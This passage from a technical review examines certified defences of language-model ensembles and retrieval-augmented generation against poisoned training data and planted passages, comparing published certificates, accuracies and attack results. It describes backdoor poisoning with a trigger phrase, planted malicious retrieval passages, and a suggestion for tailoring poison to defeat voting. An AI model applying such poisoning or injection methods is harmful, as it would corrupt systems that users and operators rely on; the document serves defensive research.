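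If the radii are correct, the maximum rule and the first-token results together give a stronger guarantee than the horizons suggest. An attacker who can make one change ($k=1$) could not force the unsafe first token on any test prompt for any of the three models, and so could not make the ensembles reproduce any of the unsafe answers word for word. At $k=9$, the same holds for at least 54.8% of prompts for OLMo-1B, 38.6% for Qwen1.5-4B and 26.2% for Gemma2-2B.

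When Ghitu and Wicker applied their five-token phrase votes to the unsafe answers, later phrases were again harder to force than earlier ones, which they again attribute to harmless boilerplate. This suggests that clean members do not always continue unsafe text. But an exact five-token match is unlikely in any case, so some of those members may have continued the unsafe answer in different words.

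## Certifying every output an attacker could reach

A certified prefix ends at the first vote an attacker can change, and a certificate against a named phrase covers only that wording. A stronger approach is to find the reachable set, which is every complete reply that an attacker within the budget could make the ensemble produce, and check the worst one. If that reply is harmless, so are all the others, even if the attacker can change some votes.

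Ghitu and Wicker point out that the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^{100}$ possible 100-token replies. But where the vote has a wide margin, only one token can win, so the set of outputs an attacker could reach may still be small enough to list.

### A reply as a tree

Suppose an attacker can make two changes to the training data behind the shop's reply about opened laptops. As before, they cannot alter the opening "Yes, you can return it within", but they can turn "14" into "30". The operator therefore has to follow one branch from "14" and another from "30", and count new votes on each.

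| Text so far | Votes for the next token | Tokens that can win |
|---|---|---|
| … within | 14: 10, 30: 7, three others: 1 each | 14, 30 |
| … within 14 | days: 20 | days |
| … within 14 days | full stop: 16, of: 4 | full stop |
| … within 30 | days: 19, business: 1 | days |
| … within 30 days | full stop: 11, if: 8, of: 1 | full stop, if |

If the votes after "if" all have wide margins and produce "if it still works", the tree contains three complete replies. All three accept the return, and the worst error is a wrong deadline. The certified prefix alone guarantees nothing after "within". If the attacker has already made the two changes, one of the three replies is what the clean ensemble would have produced.

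If every path through the tree has at most $m$ positions where two tokens can win, and only one token can win at every other position, the tree contains at most $2^m$ replies. That is 1,024 replies for ten uncertain positions and over a million for twenty. Making a reply longer adds no branches if only one token can win at each added position.

But a single weak vote can end the search. All tokens without votes are equally hard to install, apart from ties, so an attacker who can install one of them can install nearly all. In the vote on the number of days, installing one takes six or seven changes, and the tree would then need tens of thousands of branches at that position alone.

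### Searching through games

Wu and colleagues developed such a search in 2022 for agents that choose their actions by vote. At each state of a game, their possible action set gives the branches to follow. The search finds a lower bound on the agent's total reward for each poisoning budget:

1. Start with a budget of zero, run the agent once and record its total reward.
2. At every state visited, find the smallest budget that would make another action possible.
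3. Raise the budget to the smallest of these numbers. Follow the new action, and every action that is possible after it, to the end of the run.
4. Take the lowest total reward of all the runs so far as the bound for this budget, then return to the second step.

Any run that is possible at a small budget remains possible at a larger one, so the search never has to start again. If rewards cannot be negative, the search can also drop a branch once its running total reaches the lowest total among finished runs.

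The printed pseudocode differs from this description in two places. It records the bound for a budget before following the last branch that opens at that budget. For each state, it also queues only the actions that become possible at the next larger budget, so actions that need a still larger budget never enter the queue. Either error can make the bound too high, so the published bounds are sound only if the code that produced them avoids both.

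The search assumes that an action in a given state always has the same result. Text meets this condition because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text. In the worst case, the number of states still grows exponentially.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on two Atari games and a driving simulator. In Freeway the agent crosses a busy road, in Breakout it moves a paddle to hit a ball, and in Highway it drives through traffic. They also tested their rule for pooling votes over recent steps, hoping that votes with wide margins would support a close one. The table gives results for 50 members trained with DQN, a standard learning algorithm. The certified changes are the average number of training runs that can be altered without changing a given decision.

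| Measure | Freeway | Breakout | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified changes, separate votes | 16.78 | 2.07 | 7.16 |
| Certified changes, votes pooled over four steps | 17.16 | 1.92 | 6.27 |
| Clean reward, one ordinary agent | 12.00 | 97.60 | 28.90 |
| Clean reward, separate votes | 10.95 | 60.25 | 29.05 |
| Clean reward, votes pooled over four steps | 11.65 | 14.95 | 13.43 |

The bounds on total reward followed the same pattern. The Freeway agent withstood larger budgets than the agents in the other two games, and Freeway was the only game where pooling consistently raised the bound. A Freeway agent moves forward in most steps, so its recent votes predict the next one well. In Highway, the agent with separate votes changed its action in about 56% of steps. Pooling cut this to 26%, which made the agent too slow to react. Pooling would work even less well for text, because neighbouring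 tokens are nearly always different.

To limit computation, the reward searches covered only 400 steps of Freeway and 75 of Breakout, and full 30-step runs of Highway. Without poisoning, the 50-member DQN agent with separate votes earned a total reward of 4 in Freeway and 2 in Breakout over these lengths. The Breakout bound could therefore fall by only two points before it guaranteed nothing.

### A fallback that the attacker cannot change

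Freeway has three actions and Breakout has four, so even a state where every action is possible adds only a few branches. For text, *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) keeps the number of branches from exploding by giving the system a safe token to use when the evidence is weak. The paper's system, RobustRAG, protects retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up passages before answering. The attacker may have planted some of those passages but cannot change the model.

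The model reads each passage separately, so each reading acts as one member of an ensemble and each planted passage corrupts one member. The token-by-token version first drops passages for which the model would almost certainly answer "I don't know". At each step, it adds up the next-token probabilities from the remaining passages. If the top token leads the runner-up by more than a threshold $\eta$, the system releases it. Otherwise, the system releases the token that the model predicts from the question and the released prefix alone. The attacker may be able to trigger this fallback, but cannot choose its token.

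Let $g$ be the top token's lead when only the clean passages count, and let $k'$ be the number of corrupted passages. Each corrupted passage adds between 0 and 1 to any token's total, so together they can change the lead by at most $k'$. Three lemmas follow:

- If $g>\eta+k'$, the system always releases the top token.
- If $|\eta-k'|<g\le\eta+k'$, it releases either the top token or the fallback.
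- If $0<g\le\eta-k'$, it always releases the fallback.

In all other cases, the method must treat every token as a possible winner, so it stops and gives the whole response a certified score of zero. The table applies the lemmas to one corrupted passage.

| Lead among clean passages | $\eta=0$ | $\eta=1$ | $\eta=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 5 | top token | top token | top token |
| above 3, up to 5 | top token | top token | top token or fallback |
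| above 2, up to 3 | top token | top token | fallback |
| above 1, up to 2 | top token | top token or fallback | fallback |
| above 0, up to 1 | any token | top token or fallback | fallback |

The search follows both options wherever there are two, scores every complete response and takes the lowest score. With $\eta=0$ the tree never branches, and a single close position makes certification fail. When $\eta$ is at least $k'$, certification can't fail in this way, but the model uses the passages less often.

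### What RobustRAG certified

Xiang and colleagues tested this decoding version with ten passages, one of them planted. For short answers, they set $\eta=0$ and measured the percentage of 100 questions answered correctly. GPT-3.5 scored each of 50 biographies from 0 to 100 by comparing it with a reference text.

| Model and task | No passages | Decoding, clean | Decoding, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
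| Mistral-7B, RealtimeQA | 8.0 | 62.0 | 37.0 |
| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | 30.0 | 62.0 | 29.0 |
| Llama2-7B, RealtimeQA | 2.0 | 61.0 | 31.0 |
| Llama2-7B, Natural Questions | 10.0 | 53.0 | 36.0 |
| Mistral-7B, biographies, $\eta=1$ | 59.4 | 71.2 | 45.6 (sampled) |
| Mistral-7B, biographies, $\eta=4$ | 59.4 | 63.4 | 51.2 |
| Llama2-7B, biographies, $\eta=1$ | 19.6 | 70.6 | 38.8 (sampled) |
| Llama2-7B, biographies, $\eta=4$ | 19.6 | 62.4 | 41.6 |

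Where a tree had more than about 1,000 responses, the researchers scored a random 100 of them to save money. The two figures based on these samples are not certificates, because the worst response may not have been in the sample.

Planted passages can't affect a model that reads no passages, so the scores in the first column are also guaranteed. For Mistral, this guaranteed level is about the same as the certified score on Natural Questions and higher than the certified score on biographies. The certificate adds much more on RealtimeQA, whose questions are about recent events, and for Llama, which scored poorly without the passages.

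The paper's best-known result, 71% clean and 38% certified accuracy on RealtimeQA, comes from a different version of RobustRAG. That version collects keywords from the separate answers, keeps the frequent ones and has the model write a new answer from them. Its certificate lists possible sets of keywords, not tokens. Across the two models, its certified accuracy on short answers was 26% to 38%, and its certified score on biographies was about 46.

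Real attacks did less damage than the certificates allow for. When one passage contained a malicious instruction, Mistral with the decoding version still answered 57% of RealtimeQA questions correctly, above the certified minimum of 37%.

These certificates assume the attacker adds a passage, which pushes out the lowest-ranked one. If the attacker can instead rewrite any one passage, Mistral's certified accuracy falls from 37% to 23% on RealtimeQA and from 29% to 13% on Natural Questions. Poisoned training data is closer to this harder case, because the attacker can corrupt any member, including the most useful one.

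### One set of corrupted members for each branch

As with a named phrase, the same corrupted members have to win every vote along a branch, which can rule out some replies.

In the laptop tree, suppose members 1 to 10 voted for "14" and, after "30 days", members 10 to 20 voted for the full stop. If "14" and the full stop win ties, an attacker must corrupt two members of the first group to get "30" and two of the second to get "if". Only member 10 is in both groups, so corrupting two members can't produce "within 30 days if it still works", and the reachable set shrinks from three replies to two. An attacker who corrupts three members could produce the third reply by choosing members 1, 10 and 11.

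Wu and colleagues' search does not enforce this constraint, because it computes the possible actions at each state from vote counts alone, without tracking which members the attacker has used. Their tightness proof covers only one state at a time, so the reward bound is valid but may be lower than the reward under any real attack.

Xiang and colleagues do enforce the constraint. When an attacker can rewrite any passage, they build a separate tree for each set of passages that could remain clean and take the lowest score across all the trees. Ten passages with one corrupted need only ten trees. An ensemble of 20 members with four corrupted would need 4,845, and one of 500 members with five corrupted would need about 255 billion.

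For large ensembles, it might take less compute to build one tree and check, at each new branch, whether any single set of $k$ members could win all the votes so far. A collective certificate uses the same kind of calculation, but for votes on separate prompts instead of successive votes in one reply.

### Later systems protect the passages

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists many defences that act after retrieval, most of which try to detect bad passages or reduce their effect. Some newer systems with formal guarantees also act on what the model reads, without listing possible responses.

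*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) has the model answer from each document separately and uses a second model to detect contradictions between the answers. It keeps the largest set of documents whose answers do not contradict each other, preferring higher-ranked documents when sets are equally large, and generates the final answer from that set. Without an attack, this method scored 73.5 on biographies using Mistral and ten documents, compared with 58.6 for RobustRAG's keyword version. The paper's main comparison does not include RobustRAG's decoding version.

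The guarantee is also of a different kind. If at most a fifth of the documents are malicious and the detector's error rates are low enough, the chance of keeping a malicious document shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. With nine clean documents, the theorem requires the detector to falsely flag contradictions in fewer than about 5.6% of clean pairs. The detector Shen and colleagues used was about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one, so it may not meet the conditions.

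*PRA-RAG* (2026) draws several small subsets of the retrieved texts and combines their embeddings, which are numerical representations of the text. The model then answers from the combined result. Here too, the protection is applied before the model generates the first token of its answer.

### What an ensemble trained on separate data would need

Ghitu and Wicker certify openings and named phrases, but not sets of complete replies. Applying the tree search to their ensembles extrapolates from the work on games and retrieval and would need two additions.

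The base model is a natural fallback because the certificates already assume it is clean, so the poisoned data cannot affect it. The ensemble could release the winning token only if its margin is more than $\eta$ votes, and otherwise use the base model's most probable token. Corrupting $k$ members can change a margin by up to $2k$ votes, so RobustRAG's lemmas would apply with $2k$ in place of $k'$. With a threshold of $\eta=2k$, the output under attack would always be either the original winner or the fallback token. It would be certain to be the original winner only if the margin before the attack was above $4k$.

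Protecting the original ten-token laptop reply against two changes would leave only the vote for "14" uncertain. Protecting it against four would leave eight of the ten positions uncertain, because only "can" and "days" have margins above 16. A tree with eight uncertain positions on every path could have up to 256 replies, though a position adds no branch if the base model would choose the winning token anyway. Without the fallback, four changes could alter only one vote in this reply. A lower threshold would create fewer branches, but some close votes could then end the search again.

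The base model is also likely to be weakest where the ensemble depends on it most. It has not learned the shop's return policy, so it would have to guess the number of days.

The ensemble could instead stop when the margin is too small, much as consensus sampling abstains. With the same threshold, the output would then either end or continue in only one way at each uncertain position, so $m$ uncertain positions would give at most $m+1$ outputs instead of $2^m$. But an attacker could cut many replies short, and a cut-off reply such as "Yes, you can return it" might still mislead the customer.

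The other addition is a way to score complete replies. A game has a built-in reward, and Xiang and colleagues had reference answers for their test questions, but a shop assistant answering a new question has neither. An operator could use a classifier to check replies for harmful content, but the certificate would then depend on the classifier's accuracy. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies, it would flag about ten in a tree of 1,024 harmless replies, and the certificate would fail. If a tree contained one harmful reply and the classifier missed it, the certificate would wrongly pass.

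The computation would also be slow. At Ghitu and Wicker's 150 seconds per response, generating 1,024 replies separately would take about 43 hours. Replies with the same opening could share some of that work, but the search would still take far too long to run while a customer waits.

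## Testing a system and reading its certificates

Searching every reply an attacker could cause takes too long for daily use, so most operators will have to judge an ensemble by simpler measurements. The certified radius alone is a poor one, because a system that ignores its training data gets a perfect score. In Ghitu and Wicker's tool-calling experiment, the base model picks the right tool for 40% of requests, and no change to the fine-tuning data can alter any of its answers. To show that an ensemble is worth having, an operator needs at least these figures:

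- its accuracy, next to that of the base model and of one model trained on all the data
- the share of answers that are both correct and certified, at each poisoning budget
- the length of the certified text, next to the length of the replies users receive
- the success rate of real attacks
- the time and hardware each token takes

### Choosing a tool with 500 members

The tool-calling experiment covers more of this list than most. Ghitu and Wicker took its 50,000 examples from Toucan, a large synthetic collection of sessions in which AI agents use software tools, and kept only those for the 150 most common tools. They fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a 16-layer model, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. One version of the ensemble had adapters in every layer, and the other had them only in the last three.

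| System | Right tool | Median certified radius | Time per response, one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | no limit | 0.3 seconds |
| Adapters in the last three layers | 54% | 163 | about 25 seconds |
| Adapters in all layers | 67% | 249 | 150 seconds |

A median of 249, almost the maximum for 500 members, means that on at least half of the requests nearly every member chose the same tool. The printed formula overstates the radius of any tool that already has votes, but this error probably doesn't affect the median of 249, because the reported radius should be the smallest one over all the other tools, including those with no votes. For a tool with no votes, the formula gives about half the leader's votes, which reaches 249 only if the leader has at least 497. The median of 163 is less certain, because a vote of 326 to 160 would produce it even though 84 changes would be enough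 to make the runner-up win.

Members can agree almost unanimously and still be wrong. The larger ensemble chose the wrong tool for a third of the requests, and Ghitu and Wicker don't report how many of those wrong choices had a high radius. The published figures therefore only show that between 17% and 67% of requests were both correct and certified against 248 changes.

The source of the agreement is also unclear. Each member trains on a shard of 100 examples, so it has seen no example for at least 50 of the 150 tools. The members presumably rely on the base model's existing ability to read a request and match it to a tool. But that can't be the whole explanation, because members with only three trained layers stay closer to the base model but agreed less.

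The most important missing number is the accuracy of one model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples. If it were 70%, using the ensemble to get certificates would lose almost no accuracy, but if it were 90%, the ensemble would make more than three times as many mistakes as the single model.

Even with that number, the experiment would provide little evidence about long text. Choosing one of 150 known tools is close to classification, since no tool has a synonym and the choice ends the task. The accuracy figure also covers only the choice of tool. Ghitu and Wicker illustrate their method with an assistant that transfers money to a client, and by this measure a transfer to the wrong account would count as correct because the assistant chose the right tool.

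For chat, the 20-member ensembles certified an average of six to eight tokens per reply against one change. That is at most 4% of a 200-token reply. An average of eight could mean that every reply has eight certified tokens, or that one in ten has 80 and the rest have none. Users would learn more from the share of replies certified to the last token.

### What splitting the data costs

Narang and colleagues compared ensembles with one model trained on the pooled data. In one experiment, they mixed medical advice with examples that teach a model to end its replies with a joke, the useful behavior in this test. They split the data into six disjoint shards, five with bad medical advice and one with sound advice, and trained one ensemble member on each.

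The experiment used two agreement rules. The first takes the minimum of the members' probabilities for each token. The second, the base-relative minimum, compares each member's probability for a token with the base model's. If all members raise the probability, or all lower it, the rule applies the smallest of these changes. Otherwise, it keeps the base model's probability. Both rules then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. The table gives the results for 320 replies to medical questions.

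| System | Ended with a joke | Gave bad medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0% | 0.9% |
| One model trained on all six shards | 87.5% | 8.8% |
| Minimum | 80.3% | 6.9% |
| Base-relative minimum | 78.4% | 1.6% |

The base-relative rule reduced the useful behavior by nine percentage points and removed most of the harm, even though five of the six members had been trained on bad advice. But requiring unanimity is risky. When one of four members had not learned to tell jokes, the minimum rule produced no jokes in 128 replies. Requiring support from only three members raised the number of jokes to 104.

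In another experiment, the members had to recognise what people want from a voice assistant. The base-relative rule was right 87% of the time and the single model 86%. Every member had trained on all the examples for this task, so the comparison does not show how splitting the examples among the members would affect accuracy. Narang and colleagues also give no certificate for either rule, so none of these results show how much worse a certified system would perform.

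### A real attack on 20 members

Ghitu and Wicker also attacked their 20-member chat ensembles with a method from *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024). The attacker edits preferred replies in the training data to mention a target name or topic, and adds "What do you think?" to the matching prompts as a trigger. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data this way. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the target appeared after the trigger than in a clean model's replies.

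| Model | Target | One model, temperature 0.25 | Ensemble, 0.25 | One model, 0.8 | Ensemble, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Immigration | 9.08 | 0.00 | 15.7 | 0.00 |
| OLMo-1B | Trump | 35.7 | 1.49 | 47.0 | 1.86 |
| OLMo-1B | Starbucks | 24.3 | 1.56 | 37.1 | 2.97 |
| OLMo-1B | Tesla | 34.2 | 2.75 | 48.9 | 5.73 |
| Gemma2-2B | Immigration | 1.33 | 0.29 | 3.34 | 0.44 |
| Gemma2-2B | Trump | 3.57 | 0.96 | 5.87 | 1.56 |
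| Gemma2-2B | Starbucks | 4.53 | 0.37 | 8.40 | 0.89 |
| Gemma2-2B | Tesla | 10.9 | 0.52 | 13.3 | 1.11 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Immigration | 33.6 | 3.72 | 40.5 | 2.90 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Trump | 26.8 | 1.41 | 32.3 | 1.48 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Starbucks | 8.87 | 0.29 | 11.9 | 0.22 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Tesla | 24.1 | 1.63 | 31.1 | 1.93 |

The ensemble did better in all 24 comparisons, usually by a wide margin. The certificates don't explain this result, because poison spread over 10% of the data can reach all 20 shards, far more than any certificate could cover. The result is empirical, and a different attack might be much more effective.

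This attack may have been easy to outvote. Fu and colleagues had a language model work the target into each reply "smoothly and naturally", so it appears in different places and different wordings. Twenty poisoned members might all tend to mention Tesla, but rarely at the same point in the reply. If each member wrote its reply separately, as the appendix describes for the stability tests, they would have to put the name at exactly the same position for it to win the vote. An attacker who knew about the vote could plant one fixed sentence at the start of every poisoned reply. Narang and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their own work, which nobody has yet tested against poison tailored to the combining rule.

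Each member trained for only a twentieth as many steps as the single model, so it may also have learned less of everything, including the backdoor. Attacking one member on its own would show how much of the protection comes from voting, but Ghitu and Wicker don't report such a test.

The single models were not especially hard to defend either. The original attack poisoned only 3% of the same data set, yet Fu and colleagues reported a higher success rate for six of the twelve pairs of model and target than the table shows for the single models at either temperature. Differences in training and decoding evidently matter a great deal, as does the choice of model. Across the 22 models in *PoisonBench*, average success ranged from under 1% for Yi-1.5-9B to 82% for Qwen1.5-14B, so results for three small models are weak evidence about a larger one.

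Results were more mixed on prompts without the trigger. At temperature 0.8, the poisoned OLMo model's rate of mentioning Tesla differed from the clean model's by 26 points, and the ensemble reduced the gap to 6 points. For Qwen, in all eight comparisons, the ensemble was slightly further from the clean model than the single model was.

Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in a single model with 250 documents. That is about as many as the 248 changes certified for the median tool choice, and far more than ten, the most that can be certified for a 20-member chat ensemble.

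### Why the members wait for one another

All members continue the same draft, so none can start on a token until the vote on the previous one is over. Ghitu and Wicker say that running the 500 members in parallel would cut the time per response from 150 seconds to 0.3. That is a best case, because each token would take as long as the slowest member, plus the time to collect the votes. The response would still use 150 seconds of GPU time, spread over 500 machines.

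The system can sometimes release a token before every member has voted. If one token leads by 14 to 1 and five members have not yet answered, it will win by at least eight votes whatever they choose, so the system can release it with a certificate against three changes.

Adapters save a lot of memory because they can all share one copy of the base model. Fully fine-tuning one model for each shard would mean storing hundreds of complete models, according to *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026). *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) reports that serving systems can keep thousands of adapters in ordinary memory, load the ones they need, and process many of them in one batch.

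Each token takes longer when a batch uses more adapters, because each adapter needs its own calculation. For 256 simultaneous requests to a three-billion-parameter model, *LoRazor* (2026) reports 22 milliseconds per token with 8 adapters and 49 with 128. A batch of that size could run 128 members on two prompts at once. At 49 milliseconds per token, a 200-token reply would take about ten seconds, not counting the votes. The 150 seconds in the tool-calling experiment therefore seem to result from running members one by one.

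Training only the last three layers also saves time. The first 13 layers are identical in all members, so the system can run them once for the whole ensemble. This takes 1,513 layer calculations per token instead of 8,000, a reduction roughly in line with the measured speed-up of 5.9 times. However, training only three layers lowered accuracy by 13 percentage points and also reduced the radius.

Phrase voting and drafting both reduce the number of rounds, but only drafting keeps the token votes and their certificates. If one member drafts five tokens at a time and each wins its vote 90% of the time, a round releases about 4.7 tokens on average, including the one the vote supplies after the last accepted token. *Speculative Ensemble* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used drafting to sample from mixtures of two or three models 1.34 to 1.85 times as fast, without changing the distribution. The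 guaranteed minimum acceptance rate is the drafter's weight in the mixture, or 5% for one of 20 equally weighted members. In a large ensemble, the gain therefore depends on how often the members agree.

Certifying a system against a specified text should take much less computation than generating one. Ghitu and Wicker prompt every member again at each token of the unsafe answer, which takes 1,200 runs for 20 members and 60 tokens. Because that answer is known in advance, each member could process it once and output its predictions for every position, which would take only 20 runs.

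The fastest option is to train a single new model, a student, on the ensemble's replies. When Narang and colleagues did this on the voice-assistant task, their students got 311 to 315 of 360 requests right, compared with 312 or 313 for the ensembles. In the joke experiment, the student kept less of the useful behavior than the ensemble (63% instead of 78%) and gave more bad advice (3.8% instead of 1.6%), though other differences between the runs may account for some of this.

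The certificate does not automatically extend to a student trained on the system's replies. If every reply in the training set stayed exactly the same under $k$ changes, deterministic training would produce the same student. This argument fails if even one reply changes. Dropping the poorly certified replies doesn't fix it, because the attacker can influence which replies have narrow margins, and so which ones are dropped.

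### Warning signs

Some problems are visible in the published figures or the description of a system, before anyone runs a test.

| Warning sign | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| High first-token scores with short horizons | The members agree on how to begin, but an attacker can change the reply a few words later. |
| Long certified stretches of boilerplate | The members may agree because small shards taught them little beyond stock phrases. |
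| Certificates reported without accuracy | The certified answers may be wrong, or no better than the base model's. |
| Sampling without fixed random numbers | Untouched members can change their votes by chance, so the stated radius doesn't hold for the next run. |
| A base model that saw the poisoned data | Every member may carry the same backdoor, and the certificate doesn't apply. |
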